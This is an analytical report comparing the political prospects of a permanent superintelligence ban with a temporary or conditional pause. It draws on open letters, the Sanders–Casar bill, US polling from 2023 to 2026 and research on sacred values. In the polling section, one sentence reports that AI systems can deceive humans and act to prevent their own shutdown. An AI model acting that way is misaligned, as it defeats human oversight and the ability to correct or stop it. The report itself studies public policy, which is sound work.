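# The political feasibility of a permanent superintelligence ban compared with a temporary pause

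## What do a permanent ban, a conditional prohibition and a temporary pause each ask for?

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies say they aim to build it. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and legislators have proposed stopping them. Some want governments to forbid superintelligence permanently, while others want a halt that lasts either for a set period or until researchers can show that the technology is safe. Journalists and campaigners often use "ban", "moratorium" and "pause" for the same proposal, so comparing the political prospects of these demands requires care with the terms.

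Definitions of superintelligence vary too. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, refers to systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another American nonprofit, use a similar definition. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform at the human level across all cognitive domains and which they expect to arrive first. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar use a broader definition.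 Their bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which could include systems that fall well short of the other two definitions.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In March 2023 the frontier was OpenAI's GPT-4. By September 2026 OpenAI had a model that its president, Greg Brockman, thought might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A limit on frontier AI stops training runs that companies have already begun or budgeted for, while a limit on superintelligence alone doesn't affect those runs until one of them nears the threshold lawmakers set. People who ask for a permanent limit usually apply it to superintelligence, and people who ask for a short one often apply it to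 all frontier AI. When a poll or a vote favours one demand over the other, the reason may therefore be how much the limit covers rather than how long it lasts.

### How each limit ends

A temporary pause, or moratorium, is a halt that its proposers mean to end, either on a set date or when an official body takes a step within its power. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, has proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. Its researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to prepare. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), a bill Sanders introduced in March 2026, would instead stop construction until Congress passes a law to safeguard the public from AI's dangers, which Congress could do whenever it had the votes.

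A conditional prohibition has no end date and stays in force until stated conditions are met. It is not sharply distinct from a pause that lasts until a legislature or agency acts, but its conditions usually describe the state of the world, such as whether a scientific consensus exists. Nobody can schedule a consensus, so the prohibition might last two years or a century, and its supporters need not agree on which they expect. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would hold until developers can build superintelligence without catastrophic risk, estimate the wait at "potentially decades".

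A permanent ban has no end date and no stated condition for lifting it. Sanders and Casar proposed one in September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Their proposal would also pause other advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

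"Permanent" means less in law than in ordinary speech. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later majority can repeal any statute if the president signs the repeal or enough members vote to override a veto. Even a constitutional amendment can be repealed. The American states ratified the prohibition of alcohol in 1919 and its repeal in 1933. Treaties of unlimited duration commonly allow a party to withdraw after a period of notice.

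A permanent ban stays in force unless lawmakers repeal it, so its opponents must assemble a majority while its supporters need only stall. A pause with a sunset clause, a provision under which a rule lapses on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, instead requires supporters to win a fresh vote to keep it. Because the US Congress has so many points at which legislation can be blocked, permanence gives a ban's supporters a considerable advantage there, though a determined majority can overcome it. A conditional prohibition depends heavily on who certifies that its conditions have been met. If lawmakers give that job to a regulator, lobbyists will try to influence the regulator. If they give it to nobody, the prohibition works like a permanent ban until a later legislature decides otherwise.

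### The open letters of 2023 and 2025

The best-known request for a temporary pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, which has 31,810 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 "for at least 6 months". They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would oversee.

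The letter asked for a pause of at least six months, but it also set out a principle with no end date: people should develop powerful AI systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Taken literally, that principle could justify a much longer stop. A week later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) more or less conceded this. It said that the regulatory measures the institute wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and defended the pause as a way to channel political will towards them. It also stressed that the pause was narrow, since most AI research would continue, existing products would stay on the market, and only the few developers able to train larger models would have to stop. A regulator could identify the relevant training runs by the amount of computation they used.

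Even so, the letter used "pause" loosely. A footnote lists human cloning and eugenics among the technologies on which society has "hit pause", though hardly anyone regards the rejection of eugenics as temporary.

None of the major AI companies heeded the call, according to the Associated Press report *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025). Elon Musk, the most prominent signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

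In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a new statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would stay in place at least until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". The full statement is thirty words long and includes no date, computing power threshold or enforcing body. It would also be difficult to establish that either condition had been met.

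The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for their work on AI, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, who also signed, drew most of the headlines. Religious signatories included Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* described Moore as one of Donald Trump's earliest supporters.

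One copy of the statement's site shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's list of open letters shows 134,015. Both figures are more than double the 2023 total, although online signatures are a better measure of a campaign's reach than of public opinion. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers and did not expect them to sign.

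### Is the 2025 statement a ban or a pause?

Reporters used different terms for the 2025 proposal. O'Brien's report described a ban "unless some conditions are met". The headline of CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* added "for now". Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) used "pause", and the Center for AI Safety newsletter used "moratorium". The institute's launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which its website now carries under a 2026 date, contains the same disagreement. It quotes Tegmark as saying that "experts want to ban it", but also quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Russell saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures. A draft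 of Sanders's data-centre bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) treats the letters calling for the six-month pause and the 2025 prohibition as support for a single moratorium, quoting one after the other.

The blogger thezvi signed the statement after declining to sign the 2023 letter. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he argued that it involves no pause at present. On his reading, a developer would have to stop only when a planned system might plausibly be superintelligent, so critics who think such systems are many years away should expect no effect on their work for years. That was a reasonable reading in October 2025, but the closer frontier AI comes to superintelligence, by whichever definition, the more a prohibition on superintelligence works as a pause on frontier AI.

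Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected to the exit clause, "until proven safe", because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. In an exchange that thezvi reproduced, he said he would have kept silent if the text had simply read "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and had thought the drafters included the clause to win over people like Ball. Thezvi doubted that Ball would really have let a flat "never" pass, and a remark about a hypothetical letter is weak evidence of how opponents would treat a real bill. It does suggest why an exit clause might not soften opposition. Critics can dismiss an absolute "never" as a statement of values, but a condition implies an authority that decides when developers have met it.

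In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast episode hosted by Shapira, Ball said that any statutory definition of superintelligence would cover systems people would want, such as one that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and threatened nobody. Tegmark, the statement's chief promoter, replied that the law need not define superintelligence. It could work like the regulation of medicines, where a company must persuade independent experts that a product's benefits outweigh its harms before selling it. Ball said that this was a licensing regime and no longer a ban, and Tegmark agreed that other industries' rules had inspired it. Licensing is in effect a fourth kind of limit, because each product meets or fails the condition separately and there is no single day on which the prohibition lifts.

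### Three meanings of political feasibility

A "feasible" limit may mean one that a government will adopt, one that rival states will agree to, or one that will stay in force. People who call a ban "unrealistic" rarely say which sense they mean.

Whether a pause needs rivals' agreement depends heavily on how long it lasts. In 2023, Future of Life Institute staff argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, so the leading companies could stop without waiting for anyone abroad. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries without global enforcement would hold off the next contender for a couple of years. Both groups favour halts and both figures are rough, but the reasoning holds even if the figures are quite wrong. A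 country can pause alone if the pause is shorter than its lead, but for anything longer it needs its rivals to stop too.

This is why a demand can do well by one measure and badly by another. A six-month pause requires no treaty, but it may end before the rules it was meant to allow time for are in place. A permanent ban, once enacted, would stay in force unless repealed, but if only one country kept it, others would overtake that country, which would be one of the strongest arguments for repeal. A conditional prohibition can attract people who would never agree on an end date, but it can then divide them when somebody announces that the conditions have been met.

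Several groups can block such a measure. Voters matter when it is adopted and at every later election. Under the 2025 statement, they would also have a say in lifting the prohibition, because public buy-in is one of the two conditions for doing so. Legislators have to pass the measure and then keep it in place. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the Republican-controlled Congress has struggled to agree on much milder AI rules and that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

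Companies can lobby against a limit or decline a voluntary one, as they did in 2023. Tegmark told O'Brien that he sympathised with their chief executives, whom he saw as stuck in a race that none of them could quit on their own, so he wanted the US government to step in. If he is right, some executives who ignored a voluntary request might tolerate a rule that bound all their competitors. Not all of their staff share management's position. The Los Angeles Times named an OpenAI researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer among those backing the Sanders and Casar bill. Investors have put money behind continued progress, and Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

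The consent of the United States and China matters most, because most frontier development takes place there. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led jointly by the two countries could bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions if those offers failed. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

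## Does the public prefer a ban or a pause?

Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, and majorities have accepted nearly every limit pollsters have described. But pollsters have seldom asked them to choose between a permanent ban and a temporary pause. They usually ask whether people approve of a single limit, or whether they prefer it to no rules at all, and support can shift by forty points depending on the alternative. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute that did separate the two positions, about as many people wanted superintelligence never built as wanted it delayed until it is safe.

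### "Never" and "not until it is safe"

Those figures come from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The public affairs firm surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It described superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". It also told respondents that Meta and OpenAI meant to build such systems, that many researchers thought they could follow within months or even weeks of expert-level AI, and that critics warned of extreme risks while proponents promised enormous benefits. Respondents also rated lists of reasons for and against development, so their answers probably reflect more thought than most voters have given the subject.

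Thirty per cent said that superhuman AI should never be developed. Campaigners more often quote 64%, which also includes people who would allow development only after someone had confirmed that the technology was safe and controllable. Subtracting the 30% leaves about 34% in this conditional group. Another 16% would let development go ahead through normal business processes or as fast as possible, and the firm classed a further 16% as ambiguous.

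The firm asked the same people about expert-level AI, meaning autonomous systems about as good as skilled professionals. For these systems, 17% said "never", while 40% wanted a halt until developers could show that the systems were safe. Support for a permanent limit was nearly twice as high for superintelligence as for expert-level AI, while support for a conditional one was slightly lower. A campaign for a permanent ban would probably do better if it targeted only superintelligence and left out ordinary frontier models.

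A separate question in the survey asked about an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 64% supported that too. The two 64% figures match by coincidence and are easy to confuse. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports both, and in one passage it attaches 64% to the demand for scientific agreement on safety and mentions "never" only as an afterthought. A hasty reader might add 30% to 64% and conclude that almost everyone wants a halt. The pause also has no end date. It is in effect a conditional ban that begins immediately and covers much more than superintelligence.

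Respondents could approve of as many approaches as they liked. Seventy-three per cent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, so at least 37% must have backed both an immediate pause and continued development under heavy regulation. Some of them may have wanted a pause followed by regulated development, while others may have agreed to anything that sounded careful. Their approval therefore shows that people would tolerate a pause, but not that they prefer one.

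A conditional prohibition can draw on both the 30% who answered "never" and the 34% who answered "not until it is safe", since people who want superintelligence never built have little reason to oppose a law that stops it for now. A permanent ban can count on the first group, but it has to persuade the second to give up the possibility of a safe version. Some of the second group may not mind, because they doubt that anyone will ever prove safety, but Bryson Gillette's survey didn't establish how many.

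Opposition was also stronger among people who knew more about what AI can already do. Of those who scored highly on the firm's quiz about current capabilities, 72% were against superhuman AI or wanted proof of safety first, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the quiz also tested whether people knew that AI systems can deceive humans and act to prevent their own shutdown, so a high score partly measured awareness of the dangers. People who rated themselves as advanced or expert users were less worried.

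Asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette's respondents put international scientific organisations and national regulators nearly level at the top. Voters were much more divided in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters: 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Fox reported no option for scientists, which may explain much of the difference. The 2025 open letter's appeal to "broad scientific consensus" fits Bryson Gillette's results, although respondents who trust scientific bodies in general might trust a particular panel less after it announced a decision they disliked.

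In February 2026 pollsters tested a sentence very close to that letter's. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supported building it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports that 45% of respondents strongly agreed, 24% somewhat agreed, 24% were not sure and about 9% disagreed. The poll surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February, with a margin of error of 4.7 points.

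That is a large lead, but the prohibition was less popular than the principles listed with it. Sixty-nine per cent strongly agreed that operators must be able to shut down powerful AI promptly, and 67% that humanity must remain in control. Only 14% were unsure about either. Respondents had also just considered six pairs of opposing statements on AI, most of which set human control and accountability against faster progress, and this can push later answers towards restriction. Even so, a quarter of them took no side on the prohibition, so opinion could shift in either direction more than the 69% total support for it suggests.

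### How the alternative changes the answer

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, that compared a ban with other policies. Likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to an "outright ban" by 66% to 21%, but preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. They preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in web panels on 10 and 11 June 2026 and reported a margin of error of 4.2 points.

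In the full question wording in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the option labelled "Ban" would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones. Developers could build them once further research had proved them safe. This conditional prohibition on all new frontier AI is both less permanent and much broader than a ban on superintelligence, so opponents of a permanent ban shouldn't quote the 21% against it. The institute notes that the ban was "explicitly temporary", although its charts call it "outright".

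The questions do measure very well how the alternative affects support for a ban. The institute described the ban in almost identical words both times, and support fell from 63% to 21% when the competing option changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. The institute interprets this as voters rejecting an unregulated industry more than calling for prohibition, and the results support this interpretation. It found a similar but weaker pattern with local data centres. Support for banning them was 57% when the alternative was data centres without AI-specific rules, but only 38% when the alternative included safeguards.

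However, the two options were not worded entirely evenly. The standards option included preventing AI from helping to create bioweapons and from evading human control. The ban option listed no specific dangers, so a respondent could reasonably have chosen standards because they seemed to address specific threats. Neither option included drawbacks, so respondents did not have to weigh a ban against, for instance, delayed medicines or a Chinese lead. When the institute presented objections to shared international safety standards, including the warning that China would continue without restrictions, 55% still supported the standards and 26% opposed them.

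Earlier in the same questionnaire, 82% had agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, so at least 48% of the sample must have held that view and also preferred standards to the temporary ban. These positions are compatible because requiring control over smarter-than-human AI would leave today's research mostly unaffected, and people may see mandatory standards as the way for companies to demonstrate that control. Supporters of opposite policies could each accurately cite a figure from this survey.

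Party differences also depended on the question. Nearly equal shares of Democrats (84%) and Republicans (83%) supported the principle that control should come before construction. When the alternative was no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban, but those shares fell to 26% and 18% when the alternative was standards. Republicans seem to share the worry but are more willing to accept a remedy that lets development continue.

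The institute had asked about superintelligence before. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported that YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for it in September 2023 and that 63% said regulation should aim to actively prevent AI superintelligence. Comparing that figure with the 21% in 2026 does not show that support collapsed, because the questions were different. The 2023 question was about a goal for regulation, while the 2026 question offered a choice between a temporary ban on stronger models and a set of standards, so someone could favour both the goal and the standards.

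### The polls of September 2026

In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal to temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently prohibit superintelligence. Sanders and Casar had already announced their bill, and researchers at the leading AI companies were publicly warning of catastrophe. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

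The firm asked about the pause and the ban together, so people who liked one and disliked the other could not give separate answers. A majority in each party supported the proposal even though it included the word "permanently", but the result does not show whether the permanent ban attracted voters, repelled a few, or went largely unnoticed beside the pause.

Within days, another poll found noticeably less support for a pause without the ban. The London research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for the news outlet Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% did not know. Grouped by 2024 presidential vote, respondents on the left favored a pause by 58% to 28% and those on the right by 44% to 40%. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could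 End Humanity* quoted Politico's description of the item as a pause on "more advanced AI models".

Support for a pause combined with a permanent ban was 20 points higher than support for a pause alone, but the ban may not account for the whole difference. Data for Progress, which tested the package, polled likely voters, and only about 7% gave no opinion. Public First, which tested the pause, polled all adults, and 22% were undecided. That share was only 13% on the left and 16% on the right, so it must have been considerably higher among people who had not voted for either main candidate. Among people with an opinion, support was about 73% for the package and 61% for the pause. Public First also offered an explicit option to continue development, which may explain part of the remaining gap. In its sample, 63% thought AI carried at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, so quite a few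 people who saw that risk must have stopped short of wanting a pause.

Support for stopping AI development falls further when respondents can choose to slow it instead. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 US adults between 16 and 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want to slow AI development, but very few want to stop it completely. This finding has little bearing on superintelligence, because a person can oppose an end to all AI development and still want to forbid its most dangerous form. But it does suggest that some of Public First's 48% would have chosen "slower" if that had been an option.

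The AP-NORC Center, a collaboration between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, ran the month's most carefully sampled poll. Between 24 and 28 September it interviewed 2,140 adults from a panel that NORC recruits by random selection (margin of error 2.9 points). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

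AP-NORC and Fox News both asked about speed and priorities rather than any particular halt. Fox News found that eight in ten voters favoured careful development over racing ahead of countries like China. Both results show that the public would listen to an argument for a pause, but not how many people would vote for one. Someone who thinks AI is developing "too fast" could support licensing as readily as a ban.

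Concern may also have grown less since 2023 than it first appears. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49% of respondents to a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, said AI development was too fast, 30% said the pace was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. Almost all of AP-NORC's respondents chose one of its three answers, so a closer comparison leaves out the uncertain. That raises the 2023 figure to about 60%, close to the 64% in 2026. The methods differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the public seems to have been cautious well before the present alarm.

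Bryson Gillette polled again at the end of September, surveying 1,000 registered voters. The survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that 58% opposed companies building it and that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The question about building it was almost entirely about superintelligence itself, but it didn't mention how long a restriction should last. It also mentioned only companies, so the 58% could include voters who would trust a government laboratory to build it.

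### A test that would isolate permanence

These questions differ in what the proposed policy would stop, how long the stop would last, and what other options respondents had.

| Poll | What would stop | For how long | Alternative offered | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Superhuman AI | Permanently | Several, including waiting for proof of safety | 30% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Advanced AI | Until proof of safety | None | 64% |
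| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Superintelligence | Until scientific consensus and public support | None | 69% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Systems stronger than today's | Until research proves safety | No regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Systems stronger than today's | Until research proves safety | Mandatory standards | 21% |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams, September 2026 | Advanced AI, and superintelligence | Temporarily for advanced AI, permanently for superintelligence | None | 68% |
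| Public First, in The Blaze, September 2026 | More advanced models | Not stated | Continued development | 48% |
| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos, September 2026 | Superintelligence built by companies | Not stated | None | 58% |

No two rows differ only in duration, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect on support. A split-ballot experiment could do so by randomly dividing one sample in two. Everyone would read the same definition of superintelligence and the same account of who would enforce the law and what it would cost. Half would then say whether they support a permanent prohibition, and the other half whether they support a ten-year one. Because the halves are assigned at random, any difference larger than sampling error must come from the change in wording.

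A third version could use the condition "until scientists agree that it is safe". That wording implies that the technology is unsafe now but might become safe, so it changes more than the length of the prohibition. A fixed number of years is a cleaner comparison with "permanently", even if the conditional wording is closer to what campaigners propose.

Such an experiment needs a large sample. Suppose that 1,000 people see each wording, and that 60% support the temporary version and 55% the permanent one. The 95% margin of error on the gap is

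1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000) ≈ 0.043,

or about 4.3 points. The gap of five points would therefore be distinguishable from zero, but only just, with a plausible range from less than one point to more than nine. If the true difference were five points, an experiment of this size would detect it only about 62% of the time. Raising that to the customary 80% would take roughly 1,530 people per wording.

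Real polls are less precise than this, because pollsters give some respondents more weight than others to make the sample resemble the population. A simple random sample of 1,007 people has a margin of error of about 3.1 points, but the AI Policy Institute reported 4.2 for its survey of that size. Weighting that heavy would widen the margin on the gap to about 5.9 points, so a five-point difference would no longer be statistically significant. The pollster would need about 2,800 people per wording to detect it reliably. Bryson Gillette reported a margin of 2.2 points for its 2025 survey, which is what simple random sampling would give, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

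A slightly larger design could also separate duration from scope. The pollster would write four versions, crossing "permanently" and "for ten years" with "superintelligence" and "all AI more powerful than today's", and show each to 1,000 people. The pollster could then compare the 2,000 people who saw "permanently" with the 2,000 who saw "for ten years", with a margin of error on the difference of about 3.1 points before weighting. The same data would show, less precisely, whether permanence reduces support more when the prohibition is broad. The 2025 survey suggests that it does, since 17% answered "never" for expert-level AI and 30% for superhuman AI.

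Campaigners might also want a forced-choice question that asks people to choose between the permanent ban and the ten-year limit, because separate approval ratings don't show which one people prefer. Each version might win 60% approval on its own, but three-quarters of people might choose the temporary one when they see both. Legislators deciding which bill to bring to a vote need the approval figures, because voters will usually face one bill at a time. The forced choice matters more when two bills compete for the same supporters.

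Every poll in the table sampled Americans. A long prohibition would also need China's agreement, but a split-ballot experiment would be harder to interpret in China because respondents may hesitate to contradict their government's position and have few ways to vote on it. The same design would work in Britain much as it does in the United States.

### From stated support to votes

Most questions that mention a prohibition come from organisations with an interest in AI policy. The Future of Life Institute published the 2025 survey in the same month as its call for a prohibition. News organisations, which have less at stake, asked more often about speed. A sponsor can influence a result without falsifying anything because it chooses the definitions and the alternatives, and it may decide which results to publish. The AI Policy Institute says that YouGov repeated some of its questions word for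 word in 2023 and got very similar results. That is reassuring about the institute's panel of respondents, but a slanted question would skew both polls.

Poll findings that run against the sponsor's interest deserve more trust. Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had targeted in his unsuccessful run for Congress in New York, launched a new organisation in September 2026. A poll for the organisation asked 1,502 registered voters which issues they cared about, and AI came last out of thirteen (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). That ranking would be unwelcome to a sponsor hoping to make AI an election issue. Half of the same voters said AI was moving too fast.

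Politicians can more easily ignore a majority on an issue that voters give low priority, which political scientists call low salience. A voter can support a ban in a poll and then choose a candidate based on prices or immigration. In August 2026, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reported that prospective Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding Sanders's proposal, although some party strategists feared the party would be caught unprepared. Voters also had no obvious party to reward. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

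Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, polled more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio before the midterm elections. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received funding from AI-backed political committees, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*. This is weak evidence about actual votes, because it is easy to disapprove of a donor in a survey, but acting on that disapproval may mean voting against one's own party.

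Opponents of AI also want different things. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* pointed out in spring 2026 that people who fear extinction, unions defending jobs and residents fighting a local data centre may not stay together. It added that some of them regard talk of extinction as industry hype. All of these groups can answer "yes" to a question about pausing AI. A permanent ban on superintelligence appeals mainly to people who fear losing control of it, while a pause on data centres or frontier models also gives the others some of what they want.

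Public opinion could harden quickly if AI's dangers affected people directly. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at the magazine The Argument, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that voters treat AI's risks as theoretical until they see the effects themselves. The magazine's polling found that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most present. Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI a priority. If he is right, a crisis might give lawmakers enough public support to pass either a ban or a pause, though that support might fade before a pause came up for renewal.

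## Does an absolute prohibition mobilise more people than a temporary limit?

A campaign needs more than agreement in polls. It needs people who will march, give money and keep refusing compromises. One argument for demanding a permanent ban is that it inspires this kind of commitment and a temporary pause doesn't. Psychologists have good evidence that people who treat an issue as a matter of principle are harder to buy off, but the evidence that an absolute demand attracts more people is much weaker. The nuclear freeze, one of the largest American protest campaigns of the twentieth century, asked for a halt and left abolition for later.

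### Protected values and taboo trade-offs

*Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) defines protected values as those that people resist trading for other things, particularly money. It traces these values to rules about actions. For example, someone with a protected value against destroying ancient forests would object to taking part in the destruction, as well as to having less forest afterwards. People with protected values tend to think that destroying a small area is about as wrong as destroying a large one, which psychologists call quantity insensitivity. They also care especially about what they themselves do or allow, which is called agent relativity.

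Agent relativity matters here because the usual objection to a halt is that a rival will build superintelligence anyway. Anyone who judges a halt by its consequences has to take that objection seriously, but a person with a protected value against building superintelligence could believe that a rival will build it and still refuse to let her own country do so.

"Sacred value" means nearly the same thing. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues defined it as a value that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", which rules out weighing it against money. A proposal to weigh it anyway is a taboo trade-off. Fiske and Tetlock observed in *Taboo Trade-offs* (1997) that people who have to put a price on their children or their loyalty to their country find the question offensive as well as confusing.

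In one of the experiments from 2000, some participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying for an operation to save a boy's life and spending the money on the hospital's other needs. Others read that he could save only one of two boys, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off because both sides are sacred. Participants respected the administrator if he thought for a long time about which boy to save, but judged him harshly if he thought for a long time about whether to pay for the operation, even if he finally chose to save the boy.

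A politician who openly weighs the risk of human extinction against company profits could expect similar treatment. But AI developers seldom describe the choice that way. They talk about curing diseases, which puts lives on both sides and makes the trade-off tragic instead of taboo. Tetlock (2003) writes in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often acquiesce after that kind of reframing. Baron and Leshner tested whether protected values are as absolute as they first seem, and also found them open to challenge.

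Not every kind of reframing works. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* (2004), Carmen Tanner and Douglas Medin gave people environmental dilemmas and described the outcomes either positively or negatively. The wording swayed participants with few protected values but had no effect on those with strong ones. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because new wording for the same outcome gives a committed person no reason to change position, whereas a competing moral claim may. Committed supporters of a permanent ban should therefore be harder to sway with slogans than with a plausible promise to save lives.

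### What happened when researchers offered money for sacred land

Most of this early work used students and imaginary dilemmas. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested the idea on people with a great deal at stake. It surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in the survey. The study classed them as moral absolutists if they rejected any trade over the issue, however much their own people would gain. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers on giving up land, 54% of the students on Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and roughly 80% of the refugees on the right of return.

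Each participant then read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. The basic version required a painful concession in return for peace. Settlers, for instance, read that Israel would withdraw from 99% of the West Bank and Gaza. The second version added a material benefit, such as a billion dollars a year from the United States for 100 years. In the third, the other side also gave up something it held sacred, but this had no practical value in the deal. For example, Palestinians would renounce their right of return, which would change nothing in practice because the basic deal already said that Israel would take in no refugees.

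The money made people who opposed the compromise without being absolutists less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on absolutists. Compared with the basic deal, it reduced the odds that absolutist students would express intense anger and disgust by about 48%, the odds that refugees would report joy at news of a suicide attack by about the same amount, and the odds that settlers would intensely support a violent response by 75%. Participants did not think the symbolic concession made the deal more likely to succeed, so they were apparently responding to the gesture itself.

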